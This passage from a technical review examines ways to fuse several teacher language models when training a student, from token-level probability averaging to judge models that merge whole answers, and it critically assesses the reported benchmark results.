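The two terms have the same form, so they combine into a single soft target. It gives λ to the word in the text and divides the remaining 1 − λ according to the teachers' fused distribution. With λ = 0.9, the teachers have little influence. If the text contains "rises" but the fused distribution gives "falls" a probability of 0.53, the combined target gives "falls" only 0.053.

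### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The simplest way to fuse K teachers is the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(v). The alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities, takes the K-th root and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

G(v) = (1/Z) · Πₖ pₖ(v)^(1/K)

In the examples below, three teachers assign probabilities to "rises" and "falls" in the pond puzzle. The table shows the probability of "falls", the right answer. In every example, two of the three teachers favour "rises".

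| Third teacher | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Teacher 3 | Arithmetic | Geometric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Timid | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Nearly certain | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A majority vote would choose "rises" every time. With averaging, a minority can win if it is confident enough, as in the top row. In the bottom row, the two averages choose different answers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that, with two options, taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging log-odds. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a nearly certain teacher can outweigh two fairly confident ones.

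Whether that is desirable depends on how reliable the models' confidence is. The same paper gives a case in which the geometric mean is exactly right. Suppose two models have independent evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1 each, or 16 to 1 combined. If each model overstates its case and reports 16 to 1, averaging their log-odds gives the correct 16 to 1. But the geometric mean also favors a teacher that is confidently wrong. If we swap the two words in the table, one mistaken teacher outvotes two correct ones.

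There is some evidence that a model's confidence is related to whether its answer is right. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied combining different models at test time in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, and found that next-token distributions were less spread out on average when answers to a set of commonsense questions were right. An average over many questions doesn't tell us when to trust a lone confident teacher.

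The two averages differ much more for unusual phrasing. Answer F3 in the pond pool starts with "Down" instead of "The". Suppose one teacher gives "Down" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, the other two give it 0.001, and each gives the rest to "The". The arithmetic mean for "Down" is 0.20, but the geometric mean is only about 0.01. To score well under the geometric mean, a word needs a reasonable probability from every teacher, whereas a high probability from one teacher is enough to keep the arithmetic mean from being negligible.

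*AVSD* (2026) compared the arithmetic and geometric means as training targets. The teachers were copies of the model being trained, Qwen3-4B, each given a different hint: the full solution to a maths problem, part of it, or only the final answer. Neither mean was better on all three competition benchmarks. A third method started from the geometric mean and added the extra support in the arithmetic mean only where the teachers pushed in the same direction. On average, it beat the geometric mean by 1.4 points and the arithmetic mean by 1.7. Since the teachers were all the same model with different hints, their disagreements may not resemble those between different models.

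### Sentences that change course midway

Averaging the teachers' probabilities one word at a time gives a different result from averaging their probabilities for complete answers. Suppose teacher A outputs "falls" 90% of the time and teacher B outputs "rises" 90% of the time. After either word, A continues with "because the rock displaced" 90% of the time, and B continues with "because the rock now takes up space" 90% of the time.

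The verdict and the explanation belong to different answers 18% of the time if we pick a teacher at random and let it write the whole sentence. This rises to 50% if we average the teachers' probabilities at each word, because both choices become coin tosses. One of these mixed sentences is "The water level falls, because the rock now takes up space in the pond", which starts like F1 and ends like R1. The calculation exaggerates the problem, because real models base each word on the words before it, so B would often change its explanation after "falls". But a student that matches the fused distribution at every step can still learn to write sentences that no teacher would have written alone.

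The geometric mean has a related problem. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of predictions. They generated 200 completions and compared each one's probability under word-by-word multiplication with its probability under multiplication of whole-completion scores. Word-by-word multiplication made "a great guy" relatively too likely and "Carl Sagan" too unlikely. The word "a" is a likely start under both prompts, and the word-by-word method has already selected it by the time the sentence turns out to be vague.

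As a check, the researchers asked GPT-2 directly for a favourite "physicist and author". The resulting probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-completion scores and 0.09 with the word-by-word scores. To approximate the whole-text distribution, their method tracks many partial texts at once and drops the unpromising ones. In their wider tests, multiplying probabilities consistently beat averaging them. They did all of this at test time and trained no student on the results.

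### FuseLLM

The best-known attempt to train a student on fused probabilities is FuseLLM, which Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*. The models are old by now, but later work still builds on the design. The three teachers were Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT, each with about 7 billion parameters, and the student was a second copy of Llama-2. Training took these steps:

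1. Take a text from MiniPile, a collection of about a million documents.
2. Have each teacher predict every next token in it.
3. Convert the predictions to the student's vocabulary.
4. Fuse them into one distribution per position.
5. Train the student with the combined loss above, with λ = 0.9.

Wan and colleagues tried two rules for the fourth step. AvgCE takes a weighted average of the teachers' distributions, with more weight for teachers that predicted the text better. MinCE keeps only the distributions of the teacher that predicted each text best. MinCE worked better on all three groups of benchmarks, so they recommend it over averaging.

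| Model | Reasoning | Common sense | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA | 33.9 | 59.8 | 18.1 |
| MPT | 33.4 | 61.1 | 17.3 |
| Llama-2 | 39.7 | 63.8 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2, trained on the same text without teachers | 40.4 | 63.9 | 14.8 |
| FuseLLM with AvgCE | 41.0 | 64.0 | 15.4 |
| FuseLLM with MinCE | 41.8 | 64.6 | 15.6 |

The fourth row is the fair baseline, because some of the improvement comes from the extra text. Fusion added 0.7 to 1.3 points over that baseline. It also sped up learning on the reasoning tasks, where the student matched the baseline's best score after 0.52 billion tokens, compared with 1.57 billion for the baseline.

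Code is the best test of whether the student learns what its other two teachers do better, since both beat Llama-2 at it. The student closed only about a quarter of the gap between Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA, and it scored below both of the other teachers. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the weaker starting model and the small share of code in MiniPile. The low weight on the teachers probably contributed too.

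They also attribute some of the losses on individual tasks to weak teachers. On a task about recognising geometric shapes, where OpenLLaMA and MPT both scored zero, the student's score fell from 34.4 to 22.8. But the baseline trained without teachers fell further, to 19.2, so most of the drop seems to come from the additional training.

MinCE can select a correct minority answer only if the text already contains it. When the text reads "The water level falls", MinCE selects the teacher that gave "falls" a probability of 0.9, because that teacher predicts the word best. If the text says "rises" instead, MinCE selects a teacher that is wrong. The method treats the text as correct, which is reasonable for published documents. With a pool of unchecked answers, a developer would still have to decide which answer the teachers should score, so the original problem remains.

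### Matching different vocabularies

Models split text into tokens differently, so their next-token distributions cover different vocabularies. One model may have a single token for "rine" while another splits it into smaller pieces. Before fusing the distributions, a method has to match up the positions in the two tokenized versions of the text, then the models' candidate tokens at each position.

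An earlier method matched only identical tokens. FuseLLM instead maps each token to the one with the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest changed letters. In the FuseLLM experiments, this change raised the reasoning score only from 41.6 to 41.8.

Aligning tokens by similar spelling can make a correct answer wrong. Zeng, Yu and colleagues show an example in which two models together answer a question about the adrenal gland. The right answer is "epinephrine". After "epineph", the assisting model correctly predicts "rine", but the alignment maps this to a token that starts a new word with "r". The result is "epineph rine", which counts as wrong.

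They also measured how much such errors lowered scores. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the best single model scored 72.1. Combining it with two others through edit distance lowered the score to 59.6, while a learned mapping between the same three models' vocabularies gave 73.0. Most of the loss with edit distance therefore came from the alignment, not from adding weaker models. Their remedy reduces the influence of any token whose probability is far from the models' average, and it raised the edit-distance score to 72.9. The drawback is that a token's probability can also be far from the average because one model is right and the others are wrong.

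These are again test-time results, where a bad token becomes part of the answer. In FuseLLM, such errors affect the student only through the 10% of the target that comes from the teachers, which may be why better alignment made so little difference.

Misalignment is more likely to occur in long answers. *When to Ensemble* (2025) describes an ensemble that begins the name "Sofia" with the token "So". A model that normally splits the name at a different point then has to continue from a fragment it has rarely encountered, and may predict the next token poorly.

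### Transporting probability

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion*, replace the fixed mapping with one that also considers probabilities. Their method, PTA-LLM, treats alignment as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. At each position, it takes the ten most likely tokens from a teacher and from the student's original model and solves

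minimise Σ c(x, y) · G(x, y)

Here G(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from teacher token x to student token y, and c(x, y) is their edit distance. The amounts leaving each x must add up to the teacher's probability for x, and the amounts arriving at each y must add up to the original model's probability for y. The method then keeps the largest amounts for each teacher token and adds up what arrives at each student token.

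If we apply the last constraint as written, no token can receive more probability than the original model gave it, at least before any rescaling. For example, if a teacher gives "falls" a probability of 0.9 and the student's original model gives it 0.3, "falls" can receive at most 0.3. This would keep the aligned distribution close to the original model's, and the researchers do find that it stays much closer than FuseLLM's does. They regard that as a sign of coherence, but it could be a disadvantage when the original model gives a correct answer low probability.

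With the same teachers and the same kind of student as FuseLLM, PTA-LLM averaged 29.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 28.5 for FuseLLM. On the reasoning tasks, PTA-LLM scored 41.08 and FuseLLM scored 41.01. The original FuseLLM paper reports 41.75 on those tasks, which is higher than either, so we can conclude little from the reasoning scores.

On seven tasks where FuseLLM had scored below Llama-2, PTA-LLM averaged 29.0, compared with 26.3 for FuseLLM and 30.2 for Llama-2. But the researchers chose those tasks because FuseLLM had done badly on them, so almost any other training run would probably recover some of the loss.

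### FuseChat

*FuseChat* (Wan, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to six chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They argue that edit distance can produce many misalignments, so they align tokens by how often they line up in the training data. Under this rule, "rine" would map to the token the other model usually has in that place, regardless of spelling.

FuseChat also fuses distributions from only two models at a time. It chooses one model as the pivot and pairs it with each of the other five. For each pair, it trains a copy of the pivot on a dataset of instructions and responses, using MinCE to choose between the two models' distributions. It then merges the weights of the five resulting students into one model, giving more influence to the parts that training changed most. A developer can add a teacher later by training one more student and merging it in.

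The final 7-billion-parameter model was comparable to Mixtral-8x7B, one of its larger teachers, and came close to GPT-3.5 Turbo on the MT-Bench conversations. Some of this performance may come from fine-tuning on good responses, which would have helped even without fusion.

The design moves the disagreement into the students' weights, where it is harder to inspect. If one student has learned that the water level rises and another that it falls, the merged model's answer is hard to predict from theirs. With a fused distribution, the developer can at least see how the teachers' probabilities were combined at each word.

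### What a single text leaves out

FuseLLM, PTA-LLM and FuseChat all have the teachers score fixed texts. Each soft target gives some probability to alternative next tokens, but the later targets don't continue from those alternatives. Suppose the text is F1, "The water level falls, because the rock displaced its weight in water". The target for the first word may give "Down" a probability of 0.20, but every later target assumes that the first word was "The". The student learns that an answer can start with "Down" but not how to finish such an answer.

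The fixed text also influences the teachers' predictions. If the text includes the claim that the rock now takes up space in the pond and continues "so the water level", even a teacher that would have answered "falls" may give "rises" a higher probability than "falls". The fused probabilities at the verdict then partly reflect the reasoning in the text rather than the teachers' own conclusions. A minority's confident answer could lose probability this way before the teachers' probabilities are averaged.

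Another problem, according to *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026), is that a student trained on text it didn't write never gets feedback in the situations its own writing leads to. If it starts an answer in a way the training texts never did, or makes a small mistake early on, it has had no practice continuing from there.

### Teachers that score the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and a teacher scores every token of it. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the mismatch between training on fixed text and writing one's own. For a token y, the reward is usually

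r = log p(y) − log q(y)

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the student gave "falls" 0.5, a teacher that gives it 0.9 returns a reward of +0.59, and a teacher that gives it 0.3 returns −0.51. Now an answer that starts with "Down" does get feedback on the words that follow, provided that the student sometimes writes one.

In 2026, many researchers applied this to several teachers at once, usually specialists in subjects such as maths, code and medicine. The standard version avoids disagreements between teachers by using a subject label to send each prompt to only one of them.

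Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, tested what happens when every teacher scores every answer. This is a form of geometric averaging. On-policy distillation minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, and for teachers with weights wₖ that add up to one,

Σₖ wₖ KL(q ‖ pₖ) = KL(q ‖ G) − log Z

where G is the geometric mean with those weights. The last term doesn't depend on the student, so matching all the teachers at once means matching their geometric mean.

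The teachers were three versions of SmolLM3-3B, trained for maths, code and following instructions. The student started from the same model as they did. These are average scores over the three skills, from five training runs each:

| How the teachers share the work | Single-skill prompts | Prompts that mostly mix skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Code teacher only | 27.8 | 27.8 |
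| Equal weights | 28.0 | 27.7 |
| One teacher per prompt, by label | 30.2 | – |
| Weights that change at every token | 30.0 | 30.4 |

Weighting three teachers equally did about as well as using the code teacher for everything. The last row is the researchers' method, TrustMOPD. At each token, it measures how far each teacher's predictions are from those of the model all the teachers started from, relative to that teacher's usual distance. It gives most of the weight to the teacher with the largest relative distance. In one answer to a maths problem with formatting rules, the maths teacher had the most influence around the numbers, and the instruction teacher had the most in the explanation and the final formatted answer.

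A large shift shows that a teacher's specialist training changed its behaviour at that point, but the change may be wrong. The method also requires teachers trained from the same starting model, so it can't yet combine models from different companies.

### When the teachers disagree

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such specialists disagree. Its three teachers, also from one SmolLM3-3B model, scored each token the student wrote. One teacher's probability was more than 2.7 times another's on only 0.62% of tokens. The share was 3.9% for prompts about following instructions.

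Removing the most disputed 1% of tokens from training lowered the student's average score by 0.52 points, and removing 20% lowered it by 0.75 points. Averaging the teachers' log-probabilities where the teachers roughly agreed, and using only the subject's own teacher elsewhere, reduced the score by 0.83 points.

Averaging can do harm even when the teachers nearly agree, probably because a specialist's knowledge consists partly of many small differences from the model it started as. If the other two teachers' predictions for some token still match that starting model's, averaging cuts the specialist's correction to a third.

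The disputed tokens probably matter because they are where a specialist has something to teach. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a single teacher in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a student only on the tokens to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the student did, less than 1.5% of the total. The student scored 64.5 on maths benchmarks, compared with 64.1 when trained on all tokens.

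They also found that the size of the reward hardly matters. A reward of +1 when the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and −1 when it is lower, worked about as well as the usual one. This leads to a simple rule for several teachers, called C-MOPD:

1. If all the teachers push a token in the same direction, follow them.
2. If they disagree, follow the subject's own teacher, unless another teacher strongly objects.
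3. If one does, give no reward for that token.

Suppose the student gives "falls" a probability of 0.5, and the three teachers give it 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first two teachers would lower the student's probability, but C-MOPD raises it if their disagreement counts as mild, because the third teacher is labelled the physics specialist. If their disagreement counts as strong, the student learns nothing from that token, which is better than learning the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues report that on maths and code, C-MOPD consistently outperformed sending each prompt to one teacher.

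In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, imbalance was a bigger problem than disagreement. Instruction-following tasks made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens, because their answers were so short, and the student barely learned from them. Correcting this and two related imbalances raised the average score from 28.1 to 31.2, close to the 31.6 of three separate students.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, found that maths and code could be taught together with little conflict. Medicine seems to conflict with both. A student taught medicine with either one did worse at medicine than a student taught medicine alone. Even though each prompt had only one teacher, the updates from the two subjects often changed the same weights in opposite directions.

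Their method, ROAD MOPD, asks the other teacher for a second opinion. If a and b are the changes in a token's log-probability that the two teachers made relative to a shared starting model, their agreement is

s = tanh(a/τ) · tanh(b/τ)

which is positive when both raised or both lowered the token. The method multiplies the subject teacher's part of the reward by 1 + ρs, within limits, where τ and ρ are settings. It also removes part of any weight update that the other teacher would oppose. Accuracy in medicine rose by 5.6 to 8.8 points over the standard version.

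Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in style or confidence can produce the same signal as a difference in knowledge. A correct medical statement in unfamiliar wording could therefore get a weaker reward because a maths teacher would have phrased it differently. The medical teacher still sets the direction, which limits the harm.

All these methods assume that the developer knows, or can infer, which teacher to trust. When seven general-purpose models answer a question about a pond, none of them is labeled as the expert, so equal weights are the obvious choice. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, equal weighting scored two to three points lower than methods that gave the relevant specialist more weight, though specialists differ from general-purpose models in ways that may make averaging look worse.

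### Access to the probabilities

Fusion doesn't work with the many commercial services that return only text. FuseLLM uses each teacher's full distribution at every position. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher to score text it didn't generate, so a service that reports probabilities only for its own output isn't enough.

Some methods use a shorter list. PTA-LLM uses the ten most likely tokens, and *H-OPD* (2026), which combines a text model with one that also reads images, takes only the top few from each teacher to limit the computation. It sets a token's probability to zero for any teacher that didn't list it. An arithmetic mean then loses only that teacher's share, but a geometric mean removes the token completely, however high the other teachers' probabilities are. For example, if "Down" is missing from one teacher's list, the geometric mean rules out F3 at its first token.

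## A judge model that writes one answer from several

A judge can merge the teachers' finished answers without the probabilities that token-level fusion requires. Fine-grained self-consistency merged one model's answers by keeping the points that most of them shared. The judges in this section have the freer task of keeping whatever is best. Two of the studies below trained students with merged answers, one using five teachers and the other using a model that merged its own attempts. The remaining evidence comes from merging answers at test time.

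### From ranking to merging

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, gave each prompt to 11 open models. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of prompts, so always using one model would miss many better answers. In their system, LLM-Blender, a small ranking model compares the answers two at a time and combines the results into a ranking. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, then reads the prompt and the top three answers and writes a new answer.

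ChatGPT ranked the results, with 1 as the best rank. The best single model had an average rank of 3.90, the ranking model's first choice 3.20 and the merged answer 3.01. Most of the improvement came from choosing a good answer, and merging added a little more. If the ranking model puts a correct answer fourth, that answer is lost because the merging model never receives it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, used no specially trained parts. They put six models' answers in a prompt and asked an ordinary chat model to write a better answer, warning it that some of the information might be wrong. In the full version, the six models also read each other's answers and wrote new ones before the last model merged them. With only open models, this method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with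 57.5% for GPT-4o. The results were clearly worse when the last model picked one of the answers instead of writing its own.

A model that answers well doesn't necessarily merge well. WizardLM scored highest of the six models on its own, with 51.3% compared with 43.9% for Qwen1.5-110B. But when each merged the same six answers, WizardLM scored 52.9% and Qwen 61.3%.

### Training students on merged answers

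All of those results come from test time. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) also trained students on merged answers in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*. Their method, Fusion-of-N, merges the answers in a single step.

The five teachers were Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters from Cohere, the researchers' own company. Command A was also the judge. The researchers took 10,000 English prompts from a public dataset called UltraFeedback and machine-translated them into nine other languages. For each prompt, the pipeline runs as follows:

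1. Each teacher answers once, at a low temperature of 0.3.
2. The pipeline shuffles and numbers the five answers.
3. The judge writes a short comparison of their content, language quality and responsibility.
4. The judge writes a new answer that combines their strengths and avoids their weaknesses.
5. The student trains on the new answer with supervised fine-tuning.

In early tests, the researchers found it important to tell the judge to discard the worst parts as well as keep the best ones.

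The control was best-of-N on the same five answers. Best-of-N is a common way to produce training data, and Khairi and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 3 used it for languages other than English. It ignores agreement between the teachers, so a correct answer that only one teacher gave can win if the reward model scores it highest. The reward model in this experiment led a public multilingual leaderboard, so it was a strong control.

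The main student was an instruction-tuned model with 111 billion parameters. The chat column gives its win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4o deciding, and the translation column gives its score on XCOMET-XL, a neural metric:

| Training data | Chat | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.8 | 82.0 |
| Best-of-N answers | 43.8 | 83.0 |
| Merged answers | 46.3 | 83.8 |

Training on merged answers produced the better student in every language on both tests, and seven of the ten differences in translation were statistically significant. Neither method used XCOMET-XL to build its training data, so the students had no special opportunity to overfit to it. In chat, though, best-of-N alone produced 21 of the 23.5 points gained, so having five good teachers mattered far more than how their answers were combined.

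The chat advantage also looks fragile. When GPT-4o compared the two students' answers head to head, the best-of-N student won slightly more often in nine of the 11 languages, and by 50.9% to 48.6% on average. Khairi and colleagues describe the two as mostly on par. A real improvement in chat should show up both head to head and against a third model, although one student can do better against a third model without beating the other. With 7-billion-parameter students, best-of-N did better at chat in both comparisons, while merged answers still improved translation by about half a point more.

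### Facts that the judge didn't know

The clearest advantage for merging was on GeoFactX, a set of geography questions in English, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai. It has human-checked answers, which the researchers used only to grade the training data:

| Source of the training answer | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Merged | 58.6% |
| Best-of-N | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 46.6% |
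| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.1% |
| Command A (the judge) | 40.5% |

Best-of-N did barely better than always using DeepSeek-V3. The judge was the least accurate of the five teachers on its own, but its merged answers were more accurate than any teacher's. If it had answered from memory, ignoring the other answers, only about 40% of the merged answers would have been right. The other 18 percentage points must come from facts in those answers or from better reasoning after reading them. This suggests that merging can keep knowledge the judge lacks, perhaps because a model can often recognise a correct fact it wouldn't have recalled.

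The judge may have just followed the most common answer, so the result doesn't show that merging recovers correct minority answers. If the five teachers made mistakes independently and never gave the same wrong answer, the accuracies in the table imply that at least two would be right on 73% of the questions. A plain vote would get all of those right. Real teachers share many mistakes, which lowers this figure, but a vote would only need to reach 58.6% to match the judge. Khairi and colleagues didn't compare the judge with a vote. They also didn't break the results down by how many teachers were right, although the fine-grained self-consistency paper did this for Python programs. The figure needed is how often the merged answer is right when exactly one teacher is.

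Much of the advantage disappeared in training. On the GeoFactX test questions, the student trained on merged answers scored 54.2 and the best-of-N student 52.4, compared with 47.2 before training. (A chart in the same paper shows 54.8 and 53.8.) We'd expect a smaller gap, because learning one geographical fact helps little with a question about another. Also, about 41% of the merged training answers were still wrong. Merging helped most in Swahili, which the judge doesn't officially support. There, the merged-answer student scored 58.0 and the best-of-N student 53.6. Merging did worse than best-of-N in Hindi. In English, both students scored lower than before training.

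### Whose wording survives

Khairi and colleagues traced the merged text to its sources by matching it against the teachers' answers and crediting each character to the teacher with the longest matching passage. They did this for 50 chat prompts each in Arabic, English and Chinese. Command A supplied 42% to 48% of the text, compared with the 20% that an equal share would be. Only a small part of the text matched no teacher, so the judge mostly copied passages and joined them. Best-of-N relied on Command A even more, choosing its answer for 52% to 77% of the prompts.

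Command A was both judge and teacher, so it may have favoured its own text. The researchers tested this by removing its answers from the pool. The judge and the reward model then both took the most from DeepSeek-V3, which had previously come second. The researchers conclude that the judge has no bias towards itself, but the result is weak evidence that it rated its own text fairly. It only shows that the judge and the reward model favour the same teacher once Command A is gone, and they may have similar preferences because both come from Cohere.

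*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the judge's choices. The study trained 240 students on data from ten teachers in six languages, and scored each teacher on the quality of its data and the performance of its students. Gemma 3 27B came first, while Command A came fourth and scored particularly low in Arabic. In the Fusion-of-N chat data, however, Gemma contributed the least overall, and Command A supplied almost half of the Arabic text. The two studies used different prompts and students, so this doesn't prove that the judge chose badly, but it does suggest that a judge's preferences are a poor guide to which teacher's text will help a student most.

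Those preferences also depended on the task. On the geography questions, the judge took the most text from Gemma. It also took slightly more from the first two answers in the list, but the pipeline shuffles the answers, so this shouldn't favour any one teacher.

Counting matched characters shows whose wording survives but not which facts do, because a judge may keep a fact and rewrite the sentence around it. In the pond pool, a good merged answer might begin like F1 and then add, in more ordinary words, F3's point that the boat is now lighter. The student would then learn F3's explanation but not its unusual phrasing. The Fusion-of-N judge is prompted to write text that sounds natural to a native speaker and contains the most relevant information, so it would probably leave out F4's ring of wet mud.

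A fact that only one teacher mentions is more likely to survive when a judge writes the answer than under a rule that keeps only common points. In the example about cleaning mould, a judge that looks for each answer's strengths could keep the single warning about mixing bleach with ammonia. That depends on the judge identifying the warning as important. Such a short sentence would hardly change the character counts.

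### Maths, small judges and hidden instructions

On maths, merging did slightly worse than best-of-N. Khairi and colleagues added maths and geography prompts to the training data and tested the students on MGSM, a set of grade-school problems in 11 languages. The student scored 85.2 before training, 89.2 after training on merged answers and 90.5 after training on best-of-N answers. At test time, best-of-N was also a little better in every language tested except German. This may be because merging helps mainly by combining parts of long answers, and a problem with one correct number leaves less to combine. Another possible reason is that reward models tend to have plenty of maths in their training data. The researchers suspect that the student and the judge had already seen some of the maths training problems, which would make this comparison less informative.

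Small models also merged badly. Khairi and colleagues tried judges from 4 to 111 billion parameters at test time, and going from the 27-billion judge to the 111-billion one alone raised the win rate by 5.5 points. The largest judge was Command A and the smaller ones were Gemma models, so size may not be the only reason for the gain. The smallest models were more useful for best-of-N, where they only had to score each answer from 1 to 5. These judges were only prompted to merge answers, but models can also be trained to do so with reinforcement learning.

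A judge that reads every answer could also follow an instruction hidden in one of them. Khairi and colleagues think merging is probably more exposed to this than best-of-N, but they didn't test it. They suggest filtering out unsafe answers before the judge reads them.

### Several teachers or one good one

Khairi and colleagues also measured how the choice of teachers affected the training data, before any student learned from it. These are win rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 prompts, averaged over ten languages:

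| Pool | Merged | Best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five teachers | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| Five teachers, with Gemma 3 4B instead of 27B | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| Four teachers, without Kimi K2 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Five samples from DeepSeek-V3 | 59.0 | 58.9 |

Merging five samples from one teacher had almost no advantage over best-of-N. The researchers take this as evidence that a pool needs different teachers.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its method, Self-MoA, samples the strongest available model several times and merges the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the same judge in both cases, merging six answers from WizardLM gave a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for merging answers from six different models. WizardLM alone scored 53.1% and the weakest of the six scored 25.4%, so the mixed pool contained many worse answers.

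Wang and colleagues had found that mixing helped in a very similar test, where six different models reached 61.3% and one model sampled six times reached 56.7%. They don't name the single model, and Li and colleagues suspect that it was a weak one. Another table by Wang and colleagues supports this. Using only answers from Qwen1.5-110B also gave 56.7%, so it was probably the unnamed model. The result rose to 63.8% when all the answers came from WizardLM, which is better than the six different models did. The two papers' results therefore conflict much less than their conclusions do.

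Li and colleagues went on to test more than 70 pools, varying the models and the sampling temperature. For each benchmark, they fitted the formula

t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the accuracy of the merged answers, q is the average accuracy of the models in the pool and d is the diversity of their answers. They put q and d on a common scale so that α and β are comparable. On a test about predicting what short programs do, α was 4.5 and β was 1.4. On general knowledge, the values were 2.6 and 1.8. More diversity helps when quality stays the same, but lower quality can easily cancel the benefit.

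Merging answers from two models did no better than merging answers from the better choice of one, even when the two were about equally accurate. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 66% alone. Merging six answers from Qwen gave 69.0%, six from Llama gave 71.3%, and three from each gave 70.7%. A developer who didn't know which model's answers would merge better might still prefer the mixture, since it scored only 0.6 points below Llama's merged answers.

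Khairi and colleagues reply that Li and colleagues studied specialised tasks, and that weaker teachers do little harm to merging on a wider range of requests. In their own table, replacing one teacher with a much smaller model lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while using a single teacher lowered it by 6.4.

The first point is better supported than the second. Li and colleagues recommend sampling the strongest model, but the single teacher here was DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers' own reward model had rated as weaker on these prompts. Removing Kimi K2 lowered performance by 2.5 points, so five samples from Kimi might have been a fairer test. The teachers generated their answers at a temperature of 0.3, and if DeepSeek's five samples used the same setting, they may have been too alike to give the judge much to combine. In the test-time experiments, which sampled Command A five times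 at a temperature of 0.7, merging beat best-of-N in nine of 11 languages.

Win rates from an automatic judge may also miss any benefit of different teachers having fewer misconceptions in common.

### Merging a model's own attempts

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, use merging for self-training. A model answers each prompt eight times, and a frozen copy of the original model merges the attempts into a reference answer. The merging prompt leaves out the original question, which makes the copy less likely to ignore the attempts and answer from scratch. In a pilot test, this omission made almost no difference to accuracy.

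The model then trains with reinforcement learning. On maths problems, the reward works as in TTRL, except that the reference replaces the majority answer. On health questions from HealthBench, the frozen copy turns the reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a response recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o checks each attempt against them, and the reward is

R = (number of criteria met) / (number of criteria)

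On the MATH-500 problems, we can compare the reference with a majority vote over the same eight attempts:

| Model | Reference differs from the majority | Reference is right when they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4.8% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.4% | 81.5% |

This is more direct evidence about correct minority answers than the geography result. For Qwen, the reference was right and the majority wrong on about 4.1% of the problems, including roughly 1% where all eight attempts were wrong. On the remaining 3% or so, the merge recovered a right answer that most of the attempts hadn't given, though a few of these may have been tied votes. The majority was wrong on about 19% of problems, so merging corrected roughly a fifth of its mistakes.

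The Gemma figures are less consistent than the Qwen figures. If the reference differs from the majority vote on 7.4% of problems and is right on 81.5% of those, it must be at least 4.7 points more accurate than the vote overall. But a separate comparison in the paper gives 75% for the reference and 74% for the vote. The corresponding Qwen scores, 86% and 81%, roughly match its row in the table. The two Gemma results may come from different runs, but the mismatch makes the 81.5% hard to rely on.

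In one problem about complex numbers, every attempt made an arithmetic mistake, though not all made the same one. The merged solution used the correct method and avoided the mistakes. The benefit seems to depend on comparing several attempts. Accuracy rose from 79% to 80% when Qwen's merging prompt contained only one attempt, and to 85% when it contained eight.

Training on these references improved all three models that the researchers tried. HealthBench scores run from 0 to 1, and the fine-tuning column shows models that learned to imitate the merged answers directly:

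| Model | HealthBench before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | MATH-500 before | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 70% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 78% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 42% | 56% |

Training the models to imitate the merged answers barely helped, so the answers were more useful as a source of criteria. The student models in Khairi and colleagues' work did learn from merged texts, but those texts came from several strong teachers, whereas these models were copying a slightly improved version of their own writing.

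In maths, it isn't clear that merging gives a better reward than voting. The Llama model reached 56% with merged references and 53% with majority labels, each with a standard error of about two points. Before training, its merged references were no more accurate than the majority vote. An older model with weaker reasoning may be unable to tell which of its conflicting attempts is right.

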